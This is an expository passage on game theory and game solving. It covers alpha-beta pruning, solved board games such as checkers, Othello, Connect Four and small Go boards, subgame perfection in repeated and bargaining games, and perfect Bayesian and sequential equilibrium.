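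A player can therefore know the whole game without being able to solve it in time. Seven gives an example in which a player chooses between a safe move, worth 0, and a risky one, to which the opponent has many replies. Only the last reply on the list refutes the risky move. Backward induction selects the safe move, but a player who checks the replies in order and runs out of time before the last one will find nothing wrong with the risky move.

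### Skipping branches that cannot matter

*Alpha-beta pruning* finds the same value as minimax but skips parts of the tree that can't affect it. Suppose White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. The numbers are White's payoffs.

| White's move | First reply | Second reply | Third reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| C | 1 | 6 | 7 |

We first look at all the replies to A and find that A is worth 3, since Black will pick the lowest number. The first reply to B gives White only 2, so B is worth at most 2. White already has a move worth 3, so we can skip the other two replies to B, whether they would give White 8 or -100. The first reply to C rules out C in the same way, so we look at five endings instead of nine.

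In a longer game, the search tracks two bounds. Alpha is the payoff White can already secure, and beta is the payoff Black can already hold White to. The search abandons a node as soon as its value cannot lie between them. As *Formal Verification of Minimax Algorithms* (2025) explains, a bound on the correct side is enough for such a node, so the search doesn't need its exact value.

The savings depend on the order of the search. If we had started with C, then B, then A, and read each row from right to left, we would have had to look at all nine endings. In the best case, the number of endings is

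*w*^⌈*d*/2⌉ + *w*^⌊*d*/2⌋ - 1,

where the brackets mean rounding *d*/2 up and down. Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues (1994), in *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?*, attribute this formula to Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore, while the Chessprogramming wiki traces it back to Michael Levin in 1961. For the small example it gives 3 + 3 - 1 = 5. For nine moves of chess it gives 35⁵ + 35⁴ - 1, or about 54 million endings instead of 79 trillion.

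The exponent halves because proving a value takes two strategies. White's strategy must secure at least that value whatever Black plays, and Black's must keep White from getting more whatever White plays. Each proof branches only at the other side's moves, which are about half of the total. The -1 is there because the two proofs share one ending, which is reached when both players follow these strategies. No other algorithm can avoid this growth, since even someone who already knew the value would have to examine about *w*^(*d*/2) endings to verify it, as Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer point out in *AlphaBeta is not as good as you think* (2025).

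Good programs come fairly close to the best case. When Plaat and colleagues tested tournament programs for chess, checkers and Othello, the first move the programs tried typically let them skip the rest more than 90% of the time where skipping was possible. The rate fell to about 75% near the bottom of the Othello trees. However, alpha-beta isn't the most efficient method on average. On the random trees that Boige and colleagues studied, it examined many more endings than a related algorithm called Scout, although the work grew at the same rate with depth for both.

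Pruning of this kind relies on the players having opposed interests. In a zero-sum game, White can reject a move after finding one bad reply to it, because Black would choose that reply or one even worse for White. In a game like the centipede, a reply that is bad for Ann may also be bad for Bob, so we can't infer from it what she would get by passing.

### Merging repeated positions

Different sequences of moves often lead to the same position. A game tree has a separate node for each sequence. But if what can happen next depends only on the position, these nodes have the same value, so a program can compute it once, store it in a table and reuse it.

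Plaat and colleagues found that, compared with perfect alpha-beta pruning alone, this made the search about four times smaller in chess at a depth of nine moves and nine times smaller in checkers at a depth of fifteen. The reduction was smaller in Othello, where a single move can flip many discs, so the same moves in a different order often give a different position. Over a whole game, though, even Othello has far fewer possible positions than possible games, about 10²⁸ compared with roughly 10⁵⁸ according to Takizawa's *Othello is Solved* (2023). Some programs also reuse a solution when only the relevant part of the board matches, a method that *Relevance-Zone Reduction in Game Solving* (2025) develops.

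Merging identical positions can give wrong results if the history affects what players may do next. Many versions of Go have a rule called *positional superko*, which forbids recreating any earlier position of the whole board. A move can therefore be legal after one sequence of moves and illegal after another that leads to the same board. Reusing a result only when the set of earlier boards is also identical avoids this error, but such matches almost never occur.

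*Solving Go under Positional Superko* (Kharma and Schintke, 2026) gives a better condition for reusing a proof. Suppose a program has proved that Black wins from some position, and it reaches the same position by another route. The proof still holds if the new history bans one of White's moves, because the ban only takes away an option from the loser. The proof can fail if the new history includes a board that Black needs to create. With this test and a few further checks, the program solved Go on a 3×7 board in 112 million steps instead of 664 billion.

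### Which board games have been solved

Researchers distinguish three senses in which a game can be solved. A game is *ultra-weakly solved* if we know the result of perfect play from the start, even if we don't know how to achieve it. On large Hex boards, for example, the first player can force a win, but nobody knows a winning strategy. A game is *weakly solved* if we also have a strategy for each side that secures the result from the start. It is *strongly solved* if we know the best play from every position.

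These categories correspond closely to the equilibrium concepts for zero-sum games. The two strategies of a weak solution form a Nash equilibrium, since each side secures the value of the game and neither can do better against the other's strategy. But these strategies may lead to bad moves after a mistake. A strong solution gives best play from every position, so it is a subgame perfect equilibrium. Pruning saves so much work partly because it leaves many off-path positions unresolved, and so falls short of subgame perfection.

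Checkers on the standard 8×8 board is weakly solved. In *Checkers Is Solved*, Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) proved that perfect play leads to a draw, after a computation that began in 1989. They used backward induction to build a database of results for all 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer, starting with a single piece on the board and adding one at a time. They also searched forward from the opening until they reached positions in the database, covering about 10¹⁴ of the game's 5 × 10²⁰ positions. They estimated that even a perfect alpha-beta search without the database would have had to cover about 10²¹.

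Othello on the standard 8×8 board is also weakly solved, and it too is a draw. Takizawa used an existing program to estimate the results of nearly three million positions from early in the game. He then picked 2,587 whose predicted results, if correct, would prove that the game is a draw. Confirming these predictions took a search of about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions, roughly one in every seven billion that the game contains. The resulting program never loses, but it may not take advantage of an opponent's mistakes.

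Takizawa proposed the name *semi-strong* for a solution that always makes the best move, even after the opponent's mistakes, but doesn't cover every position. *Semi-Strongly solved* (2024) gives some idea of the extra computation this requires. In an Othello computation far smaller than Takizawa's, a weak solution required 1.3 billion positions and a semi-strong one required 43 billion. A partial count for a strong solution had already passed 4 trillion.

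Strong solutions exist for some smaller games. Programs could already find the best move in any Connect Four position by searching. *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware* (2025) produced a complete look-up table for the standard board, which researchers had thought infeasible.

Go is solved only on small boards. By October 2026, Kharma and Schintke had found the results under positional superko for almost all boards with up to 30 points. On the 5×5 board, the first player can take all 25 points, but on 5×6 the winning margin is only 4. The rule about repetition can change the result a lot. On a 4×7 board, the first player wins all 28 points under a simpler rule, but the margin is 12 under superko. Kharma and Schintke estimate that solving a 6×6 board would take at least 10¹⁴ steps, or about 50 days on one of their machines, and they consider this out of reach without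 a major advance. The work grows about tenfold for every two or three points added, and the standard board has 361 points.

Chess also remains unsolved, according to *Strongly Solving 2048 4x3* (2025), and it is not among the solved games that Kharma and Schintke listed a year later. Schaeffer and colleagues put the number of chess positions at between 10⁴⁰ and 10⁵⁰, roughly the square of the number in checkers. Takizawa suggests that chess might be the next major game to be weakly solved, but thinks this may take theoretical breakthroughs as well as faster computers.

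## Subgame perfection with simultaneous moves or an endless horizon

Ordinary backward induction requires that players move one at a time, see all earlier moves and eventually stop. Many dynamic games don't meet all of these conditions. For example, two firms may set prices simultaneously every month without knowing which month will be the last. Subgame perfection still applies to such games, but finding the equilibria requires other methods.

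### What counts as a subgame

With perfect information, a *subgame* is a decision node and everything after it. In other games, it must also contain either all or none of the nodes in each information set. Otherwise a player might not know whether play was inside the subgame, and we couldn't analyse it as a game of its own. The whole game counts as a subgame of itself. A strategy profile is still a *subgame perfect equilibrium* if its strategies form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame.

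Selten's 1965 study was about competing firms whose customers react slowly to prices. He found a natural equilibrium, but then saw that the model had many others, and he wanted a definition that would pick out the natural one.

To apply the definition to simultaneous moves, suppose that after entry in the entry game, each firm picks the North or the South of the market without seeing the other's pick. The entrant's payoff is listed first.

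| | Incumbent picks North | Incumbent picks South |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant picks North | -2, -2 | **1**, **-1** |
| Entrant picks South | **-1**, **1** | -2, -2 |

If the entrant stays out, the payoffs are (0,2) as before. This game has two subgames, the whole game and the part after In. If we draw the entrant's pick after In before the incumbent's, the incumbent's two nodes share an information set, so neither starts a subgame.

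### Solving the last subgames first

*Generalised backward induction* works on whole subgames instead of single moves:

1. Take a subgame that contains no smaller subgame, and find its Nash equilibria.
2. Choose one of them, and replace the subgame with an ending that has its payoffs.
3. Repeat until the whole game is solved.
4. Go back and do the same for every other choice in step 2.

The subgame after the entrant plays In has three equilibria. In the first, the entrant takes the North, the incumbent takes the South, and the entrant gets 1. In the second, they do the reverse and the entrant gets -1. In the third, each firm picks the North with probability ¾ and expects -1.25. Staying out gives the entrant 0, so it enters under the first equilibrium and stays out under the other two. The game therefore has three subgame perfect equilibria. The incumbent can now deter entry with a credible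 plan, because taking the North is its best response if it expects the entrant to take the South.

Game theorists used this procedure for decades without a general proof that it works. As Kaminski (2019) points out in *Generalized Backward Induction*, a proof is needed because subgame perfection is defined on the subgames of the original game, but after the first replacement the procedure is applied to a different, smaller game. Kaminski proved that a profile is subgame perfect in the whole game exactly when the part of it in the removed subgame and the part in the reduced game are each subgame perfect there.

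One direction holds because any profitable deviation in either part would also be profitable in the whole game. For the other, suppose that both parts are equilibria and a player considers changing some moves before the subgame and some inside it. The changes inside can't raise the player's payoff there, so the player does at least as well by undoing them. The remaining changes are a deviation in the reduced game, where no deviation is profitable. Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium at each step, so every finite game with perfect recall has a subgame perfect equilibrium.

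The number of equilibria can grow very quickly. Kaminski gives the example of two players who each pick left or right, get 1 if they match and 0 if they don't, and then play once more. The second round consists of four subgames, one for each result of the first. Each subgame has three equilibria (both pick left, both pick right, or both toss a coin). The first round also has three once we fill in the later payoffs, so the whole game has 3⁵ = 243 subgame perfect equilibria.

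Some of these equilibria can be very implausible when players vote. Kaminski analyses a Roman Senate trial in which three groups of senators decided a freedman's fate. Under the usual rules, they would first vote on whether to execute him and, if they chose not to, on whether to banish or acquit him. Two of the groups ranked execution last, and any two groups formed a majority. Yet there is a subgame perfect equilibrium in which all three vote for execution, because no group can change the result by switching its vote alone. If we also rule out weakly dominated votes in every subgame, only one equilibrium is left, in which the Senate banishes him.

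If hidden information leaves no smaller part of the tree that can be solved separately, the only subgame is the whole game, so every Nash equilibrium is subgame perfect. When there are smaller subgames, the procedure is practical. Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2026), in *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, report that they had earlier implemented it for games with hidden moves. They used it in a method that builds a simplified model of a complicated game from simulations, and reached a good model faster than with ordinary Nash equilibria.

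### The prisoner's dilemma with a known last round

In the *prisoner's dilemma*, Ann and Bob each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Ann defects | 4, 0 | **1**, **1** |

Defecting gives a player 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to defect.

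Now suppose that they play ten rounds, see the result of each, and add up their payoffs. There are four possible results per round, so the game has 1 + 4 + 16 + … + 4⁹ = 349,525 subgames, but we can solve all the subgames that start in the same round together. In round 10 both players defect, whatever has happened before. Round 10 therefore adds 1 to each player's total whatever they do in round 9, so it doesn't change their incentives, and both defect in round 9 too. The same argument works back to round 1. Each player ends up with 10, although they would have had 30 by cooperating throughout. Kaminski proves the general result that if a finite game has only one subgame perfect equilibrium, and it is repeated a known number of times, the only subgame perfect equilibrium of the repeated game is to play that equilibrium in every round.

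As in the centipede game, Nash equilibrium gives the same outcome. Take the last round in which a player might cooperate. Both players defect in every later round and get 1 each time. By defecting in that round instead, the player gains 1 immediately and can still get at least 1 in each later round by continuing to defect.

The argument does rely on players pursuing every last gain. Suppose that Ann and Bob play 100 rounds, and both plan to cooperate until someone defects and to defect from then on. The best deviation is to defect in round 100, which raises a total of 300 by only 1. Roy Radner showed in 1980 that players who put up with small losses like this can cooperate for most of a long game. Benoît and Krishna (1998), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, note a weakness in this explanation. The loss is small compared with the payoff from the whole game, but it can be large compared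 with what is still at stake near the end. In round 100, a player who defects gets 4 instead of 3. (Slight doubts about the other player's payoffs can also keep cooperation going.)

### How a second equilibrium makes cooperation possible

The unravelling starts because the last round has only one equilibrium, so players can't make their behaviour there depend on what happened earlier. Suppose we add a third action, Truce. Both players get 2.5 if both choose it, and both get 0 if only one does.

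| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects | Bob chooses Truce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 0, 0 |
| Ann defects | 4, 0 | **1**, **1** | 0, 0 |
| Ann chooses Truce | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | **2.5**, **2.5** |

In a single round, cooperation is still not an equilibrium, but there are now two pure equilibria, one much better than the other. With two rounds, the players can plan to cooperate in the first, then choose Truce in the second if both cooperated and defect otherwise. A player who defects in round 1 gains 4 - 3 = 1 in that round but loses 2.5 - 1 = 1.5 in round 2, so deviating gives at most 5 in total, compared with 5.5 for following the plan.

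The threat is credible because defecting is a best response if the other player defects. Generalised backward induction finds this equilibrium when we choose Truce in the subgame that follows mutual cooperation, and mutual defection in the other eight. Other choices give other equilibria. Even with only pure strategies, there are 2⁹ = 512 ways to choose an equilibrium for each of the nine subgames.

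With more rounds, the players can cooperate in all but the last, so their average payoff approaches 3. *Finitely Repeated Games* (Benoit and Krishna, 1985) proves more generally that, under weak conditions, a long enough finite game has subgame perfect equilibria whose average payoffs come close to any feasible payoffs that give each player more than the lowest payoff the others can force on that player. One condition is that every player has at least two different equilibrium payoffs in the one-round game. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem* (Smith, 1995) shows that it is enough for one player to have two, provided that threats against that player make it possible to vary a second player's payoff, and so on until there is a threat against everyone.

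These threats may still be hard to believe if the players can talk. After a defection in round 1, both would rather choose Truce than carry out the punishment, since they would get 2.5 instead of 1. If they expect to forgive each other, a player loses nothing by defecting in round 1, and cooperation breaks down. Subgame perfection doesn't exclude plans with such punishments, because it only considers deviations by one player at a time. Benoit and Krishna (1993), in *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games*, studied equilibria that avoid this problem. As the game gets longer, the payoffs from these equilibria approach either a single point or a connected set of efficient points, where nobody can gain without someone else losing.

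### Checking one deviation at a time

If a game might go on forever, there are no last subgames to start from. One can still guess a strategy profile and check whether it is subgame perfect, but each player has infinitely many deviations to check. The *one-shot deviation principle* makes the check manageable. It states that a profile is subgame perfect if and only if no player can gain, after any history, by changing a single action and then going back to the original strategy.

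This always holds in finite games. Infinite games need an extra condition, usually *continuity at infinity*, which means that events in the distant future hardly matter. Manea (2016) defines it in *Single-Deviation Principle and Bargaining*. Let *h* and *h′* be two complete histories of play that agree up to stage *t*. For every player *i*, the largest possible difference |uᵢ(*h*) - uᵢ(*h′*)| between such histories must shrink to zero as *t* grows.

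The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that no single change is ever profitable, but that some more complicated deviation gains an amount ε.

- By continuity at infinity, there is a stage so late that what the player does after it affects the payoff by less than ε/2. Let the player return to the original strategy from then on. The deviation still gains more than ε/2, and it now covers only a finite number of stages.
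- Look at the last stage at which it differs from the original strategy. Given any history up to that stage, the player is making a single change, which can't be profitable. Undoing it therefore costs nothing.
- Do the same for the stage before, and so on. Eventually the player is back at the original strategy without having lost anything, so the deviation can't have been profitable.

Without such a condition, a profile can pass every one-shot test and still not be subgame perfect. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger (2015) show this in *Does Backwards Induction Imply Subgame Perfection?* with an endless centipede in which both players always get the same payoff. Stopping at moves 1, 2, 3 and 4 gives each player -1, ½, -⅓ and ¼, and so on, but if nobody ever stops, both get 1. Suppose Ann, who has the odd moves, always passes, and Bob always stops. Bob then stops at move 2 and both get ½. If he passes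 once, Ann passes too and he stops at move 4, which gives only ¼. Ann can't gain by stopping, since her payoff would be negative. The profile therefore passes every one-shot test, but it isn't even a Nash equilibrium, because Bob could get 1 by never stopping.

The payoff gets closer to 0 the later someone stops, then jumps to 1 if nobody does. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger proved that only upward jumps of this sort can make the principle fail, so it still holds if a player's payoff suddenly drops in the limit. It also holds without any continuity condition if one can always identify each player's last decision.

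### Cooperation without a known end

Suppose Ann and Bob play the original prisoner's dilemma forever, and each round counts *d* times as much as the one before, where the *discount factor d* is between 0 and 1. It can represent impatience, or the probability that there will be another round. Histories that agree for the first *t* rounds can differ in payoff by at most 4*d*ᵗ/(1 - *d*), which shrinks to zero as *t* grows, so the one-shot deviation principle applies.

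Let both players cooperate until someone defects, and then defect forever. After a defection, the other player will defect whatever happens, so cooperating in one round would just cost 1. Before any defection, a player who defects gains 1 now but gets 1 instead of 3 in every later round. The later losses add up to 2*d* + 2*d*² + … = 2*d*/(1 - *d*). Defecting is therefore unprofitable if

2*d*/(1 - *d*) ≥ 1, or *d* ≥ ⅓.

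If *d* is the probability of another round, a one-in-three chance is enough for an equilibrium with full cooperation, even though the game then lasts only 1.5 rounds on average. A game of exactly a million rounds has no such equilibrium.

Below ⅓, no equilibrium of this game involves any cooperation. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) gives a version with different payoffs in which the same jump happens at ½.

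The principle can also show that a plan isn't subgame perfect. *Tit for tat* means cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's last move. If both players use it, they are in Nash equilibrium whenever *d* is at least ⅓. But suppose that Bob has just defected while Ann cooperated. Under tit for tat, Ann defects now and the players then take turns defecting, so she gets 4 + 0 + 4*d*² + 0 + … = 4/(1 - *d*²). If she forgives him once, both cooperate from then on, and she gets 3/(1 - *d*). Forgiving is better if *d* is above ⅓, so tit for tat isn't subgame perfect for players this patient.

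An infinite horizon doesn't guarantee cooperation. Benoît and Krishna give an example in which the discount factor falls over time towards ½. The players get 2 each if they cooperate and 0 each if they both defect, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets *x* while the cooperator gets -3. If *x* is 5, defecting gains 3, but far in the future the threat of permanent defection lowers a player's payoff by only slightly more than 2. Cooperation is therefore impossible in late rounds, which makes it impossible in every earlier round too, however slowly the discount factor falls. If *x* is 4, defecting gains only 2 and cooperation survives. Both games last forever, so their length can't explain the difference. Benoît and Krishna conclude that cooperation depends on whether the later part of a game, finite or infinite, allows severe enough threats.

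### Dividing a pie

Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, solved a different kind of game that can also go on forever. Ann proposes how to divide a pie of size 1. If Bob accepts, the game ends. If he rejects, he makes the next proposal, and they take turns until someone accepts. Each round of delay multiplies the value of a share by a factor *d* < 1, which we assume is the same for both players.

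Any division can be a Nash equilibrium. For example, Ann could always insist on 99% of the pie, and Bob could give in. But with *d* = 0.9, Ann's threat to turn down 98% is not credible, because even 99% in the next round would be worth only 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891 to her now.

To find a subgame perfect equilibrium, suppose that whoever proposes always gets a share *x*. A player who rejects an offer becomes the next proposer and gets *x* one round later, which is worth *dx* now. The proposer therefore has to offer *dx*, and there is no reason to offer more. This leaves *x* = 1 - *dx*, so

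*x* = 1/(1 + *d*).

With *d* = 0.9, Ann asks for about 0.526 and Bob accepts 0.474 at once. We can check this with one-shot deviations. If Bob rejects, he gets 0.526 a round later, which is worth the same 0.474 now. If Ann asks for more, Bob rejects and she gets 0.474 a round later, which is worth about 0.426 now.

The equilibrium payoffs are also unique. Rubinstein's proof is hard, but Rasmusen (2001) points to an easier one that seems to go back to Avner Shaked and John Sutton. Let *M* and *m* be the most and the least that a proposer can get in any subgame perfect equilibrium. A responder can't get more than *dM* by waiting, so accepts any offer above that. Hence *m* ≥ 1 - *dM*. A responder can also get at least *dm* by waiting, so *M* ≤ 1 - *dm*. Subtracting gives *M* - *m* ≤ *d*(*M* - *m*), which is possible only if *M* = *m*.

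Bob accepts Ann's offer although he is indifferent. In equilibrium he must, because if he accepted only offers above 0.474, Ann would want to offer the smallest amount above 0.474, and there isn't one. Kaminski finds the same effect in a model of lawmaking. A committee that wants a policy of 0 makes a proposal to a legislature that wants 2, and if the legislature rejects it, the policy stays at 3. The legislature is indifferent between 1 and 3. If it rejected 1, the committee would have no best proposal, so generalised backward induction discards that branch. In the only equilibrium, the committee proposes 1 and the legislature accepts.

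Ann's advantage from moving first disappears as *d* approaches 1 and the split approaches one half. Differences in patience matter more. Manea's equations for unequal discount factors give the first proposer (1 - *d*₂)/(1 - *d*₁*d*₂), where *d*₁ is the proposer's factor and *d*₂ is the other player's. If Ann proposes first with a factor of 0.9 and Bob's is 0.8, she gets about 0.71. If their factors are swapped, she gets about 0.36.

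The result depends a lot on how delay hurts the players. Rubinstein also considered the case where each round of delay reduces a player's payoff by a fixed amount instead of a fraction of the share. If Ann loses even slightly less per round than Bob, she gets the whole pie. The equilibrium may also not be unique. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, Busch and Wen (1995) had the players' payoffs in each round of disagreement depend on a further game played in that round, and found that there can then be many subgame perfect equilibria.

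### The folk theorem

Repeated games normally have many equilibria. The *folk theorem* gets its name because game theorists knew an early version of it before anyone published it. The theorem uses a player's *minimax payoff*, the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a player who responds as well as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma this is 1. Payoffs are feasible if they are a weighted average of the payoffs in the table. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that in a two-player game, any feasible payoffs that give both players more than their minimax payoffs are the average payoffs of some subgame perfect equilibrium, if the players are patient enough.

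This allows very unequal arrangements. Suppose Ann always cooperates, while Bob cooperates in only 7 of every 20 rounds. Ann averages 3 × 0.35 = 1.05, and Bob averages 3.65. If either of them departs from the pattern, both defect forever. Ann would then get 1 per round, so if she is very patient, she does better by accepting exploitation. Equal cooperation, taking turns and permanent defection are also equilibria.

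Permanent defection is enough of a threat here because it holds both players to their minimax payoffs. In other games, no equilibrium of the single round is that harsh, and the players must punish a deviation by acting against their own immediate interests. In Fudenberg and Maskin's proof, each player holds the other to the minimax payoff for a fixed number of rounds, then both return to the original pattern. If either player departs from the punishment, it starts again. The punishment must be long enough to outweigh the gain from deviating, but short enough that both players prefer completing it to restarting it.

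The theorem can fail with three or more players. Fudenberg and Maskin describe a game in which three players each pick one of two options, and all of them get 1 if all three match and 0 otherwise. Any two players can hold the third to 0 by picking different options. But they also get 0 themselves, and they can't be rewarded afterwards without rewarding the third player too. Whatever the players do in a round, at least one can get an expected ¼ or more by deviating, so no subgame perfect equilibrium has an average payoff below ¼. The theorem does hold for three or more players if each player's payoff can be varied separately.

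The folk theorem can show whether an agreement could enforce itself without courts or contracts, but it also implies that subgame perfection predicts little. Benoît and Krishna describe the set of equilibrium outcomes as "essentially unrestricted" when players care enough about the future. If two firms keep their prices high for years, subgame perfection can explain why neither undercuts the other, but it could have explained a price war equally well. Predicting which equilibrium people will play requires other information, such as their history or what they have said to each other.

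### Games with no first move

An endless past causes different problems from an endless future. In *Games with infinite past* (2025), Ashkenazi-Golan, Flesch and Solan study games with perfect information that have a last stage but no first one, with stages numbered …, -2, -1, 0. The model is meant for interactions whose beginning is unclear, such as the rivalry between Coca-Cola and Pepsi.

Backward induction gives an action for every position in such games, since there is a last stage to start from and only finitely many stages remain at any point. But without a starting position, there may be no course of play consistent with these actions. Suppose a single player follows the rule "play 0 if every earlier action was 1, and otherwise play 1". If the player has always played 1, they broke the rule at every stage. If the player ever played 0, every earlier action must have been 1, but the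 rule required 0 at those earlier stages too. So no sequence of actions fits the rule. Other rules fit more than one sequence. For example, "repeat the previous action" is consistent with always playing 0 and with always playing 1.

For this reason, Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues define an equilibrium as a strategy profile together with a course of play that fits it. Some games have no equilibrium, even with one player. In one of their examples, the player gets a payoff of 0 for always playing 1. Otherwise, each 1 adds to the payoff, and recent ones add more. A player who has always played 1 should play 0 at the last stage. A player who has played 0 exactly once would do better to have played it a stage earlier, where it lowers the payoff less. A player who has played 0 more than once would do better to replace one of those 0s with a 1. The player can therefore improve on every course of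 play. Backward induction gives the impossible rule above.

The payoff in this example is discontinuous because it rises towards 1 as the single 0 moves further into the past, but is 0 when there is no 0 at all. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues proved that an equilibrium exists if payoffs are continuous, so that actions in the distant past hardly matter, and if who moves also depends continuously on the history. The one-shot deviation principle has a similar condition, but in games with an endless future that condition lets us check an equilibrium we have already found, while here it ensures that one exists.

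## Solving games in which players cannot see every move

Testing a threat with subgame perfection means examining the part of the game in which a player would have to carry it out. That part must be a subgame, and a single hidden move can keep it from being one.

Suppose the entrant in the entry game can enter by building a factory or by importing its goods. The incumbent sees that the entrant has entered, but not how. The entrant's payoff is listed first.

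| | Incumbent fights | Incumbent shares |
|---|---|---|
| Out | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Build | -1, -1 | 2, 1 |
| Import | -1, -1 | 1, 1 |

The incumbent's two nodes form one information set, so neither can start a subgame. The only subgame is the whole game, so every Nash equilibrium, including (Out, Fight), is subgame perfect. But the threat to fight is still empty. After either kind of entry, the incumbent gets 1 from sharing and -1 from fighting, so it should share whatever it believes about the entrant.

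Redrawing the tree solves the problem here. If the entrant first chooses between Out and In, and then chooses how to enter, the second choice starts a subgame in which the incumbent always shares, so subgame perfection again rejects (Out, Fight). But it is odd for the answer to depend on how the tree is drawn, and redrawing doesn't always help. In *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, Hillas and Kohlberg discuss a similar game and add a chance move that determines which kind of entry gives the higher payoff. Only the entrant observes the result. The incumbent's information set then covers both results, and it is hard to draw a tree with a useful subgame.

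### Why the last move cannot be settled first

An obvious repair is to require a best action at every information set. This is easy when the same action is best at every node in the set, but usually it isn't. Suppose that importers are easy to drive out:

| | Incumbent fights | Incumbent shares |
|---|---|---|
| Out | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Build | -1, -1 | 2, 1 |
| Import | -2, 2 | 1, 1 |

Let μ be the probability the incumbent assigns to Build once it sees an entry. Fighting gives it an expected payoff of -μ + 2(1 - μ) = 2 - 3μ and sharing gives 1, so it should fight if μ is below one third and share if μ is above. Backward induction would start with the incumbent's decision, but we can't solve that decision until we know μ. And μ depends on what the entrant does, which depends on how the entrant expects the incumbent to respond.

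The solution therefore has to include beliefs. An *assessment* is a pair (σ, μ), where σ is a strategy profile and μ gives a probability to each node in every information set. It is *sequentially rational* if, at every information set *I* of every player *i*,

Σ μ(*h*) Uᵢ(σ | *h*) ≥ Σ μ(*h*) Uᵢ(sᵢ, σ₋ᵢ | *h*) for every strategy sᵢ,

where the sums run over the nodes *h* in *I*, and Uᵢ(· | *h*) is the expected payoff from *h* onwards.

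If play reaches *I* with positive probability, Bayes' rule determines the belief μ(*h*), which is the probability of reaching *h* divided by the probability of reaching *I*. If an entrant builds with probability 0.2 and imports with probability 0.3, the belief that it built is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. If the entrant always stays out, the formula gives 0/0, and the belief then concerns, as Milchtaich puts it, an event that should not have happened.

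### Perfect Bayesian equilibrium

The weakest solution of this kind, *weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, requires players to be sequentially rational at every information set and to update their beliefs by Bayes' rule wherever it applies. It rules out (Out, Fight) in the first game, where no belief justifies fighting, but allows it in the second if the incumbent believes that any entrant is probably an importer.

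The weak version allows any belief off the path, even one that contradicts the strategies. The second game can be drawn in two steps, so that the entrant chooses In before choosing how to enter. The entrant plans to stay out. If it ever went in, it would build, because building is better for it than importing, whatever the incumbent does. The incumbent plans to fight because it believes that an entrant would import. This is a weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium, but it isn't subgame perfect, because the incumbent's best response to Build is to share.

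Game theorists have proposed several stronger definitions under the name *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, a notion that Milchtaich calls "somewhat nebulous". Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole defined theirs only for a restricted class of games. Bonanno's general definition, which Konicki and colleagues adopt, ranks all the nodes in the tree by plausibility. The node an action leads to is as plausible as the node before it if the strategy gives that action positive probability, and less plausible otherwise. At each information set, beliefs must give positive probability to all of the most plausible nodes and to no others.

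In the two-step drawing, going in lowers plausibility, building then leaves it unchanged, and importing lowers it again, so the incumbent must believe that the entrant chose Build, and it shares. If the entrant instead picks Out, Build or Import in a single step, Build and Import are both departures from its strategy, and the definition does not determine which is less plausible, so (Out, Fight) survives in the single-step drawing.

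### Sequential equilibrium

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, restricted off-path beliefs differently. An assessment (σ, μ) is *consistent* if there is a sequence of strategy profiles σ¹, σ², … that converges to σ, where each profile gives every action positive probability and the beliefs μ¹, μ², … derived from the profiles by Bayes' rule converge to μ. Bayes' rule always gives these beliefs because play can reach every information set under each profile. A *sequential equilibrium* is an assessment that is consistent and sequentially rational.

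If the entrant in the single-step drawing imports with probability ε and builds with probability ε², the incumbent's belief in Build is ε²/(ε + ε²) = ε/(1 + ε). This goes to 0 as ε does, so the incumbent may consistently believe that an entrant imports. Swapping the two probabilities would make the belief in Build go to 1. In the two-step drawing, an entrant whose strategy is close to the original plan almost always builds after going in, so the incumbent must believe Build. (Out, Fight) is therefore a sequential equilibrium in the single-step drawing but not in the two-step drawing. Hillas and Kohlberg present a similar pair of trees, which they consider strategically identical.

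The need for a limit is harder to justify than sequential rationality. Kreps and Wilson claimed that consistent beliefs are always "structurally consistent", meaning that a player who reaches an unexpected information set could explain it by supposing that everyone had followed some other strategy profile. Kreps and Ramey showed that this is false in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality* (1987). Hillas and Kohlberg point to a later justification by Kohlberg and Philip Reny, who derived consistency from the idea that seeing one play of the game wouldn't change what players expect in an identical situation.

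### Trembling hands

Selten had already used small probabilities to deal with hidden moves. In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975), he admitted that he had used the word "perfect" prematurely, renamed the old concept "subgame perfect" and introduced a stronger one.

His three-player example became known as Selten's horse, after the shape of its tree. Ann can go down, which gives Carol the move, or across, which gives Bob the move. Bob can then go down, which also gives Carol the move, or across, which ends the game. Carol picks left or right without knowing who went down. The payoffs are listed for Ann, Bob and Carol in that order.

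| | Carol picks left | Carol picks right |
|---|---|---|
| Ann goes down | 0, 0, 0 | 3, 2, 2 |
| Ann goes across, Bob goes down | 0, 0, 1 | 4, 4, 0 |
| Both go across | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

In one Nash equilibrium, Ann goes down, Carol picks right, and Bob would go across. Bob never moves, so his plan doesn't affect his payoff. But if he got to move and still expected Carol to pick right, he would get 4 by going down and only 1 by going across. Subgame perfection doesn't rule out his plan, because a subgame starting at his node would split Carol's information set.

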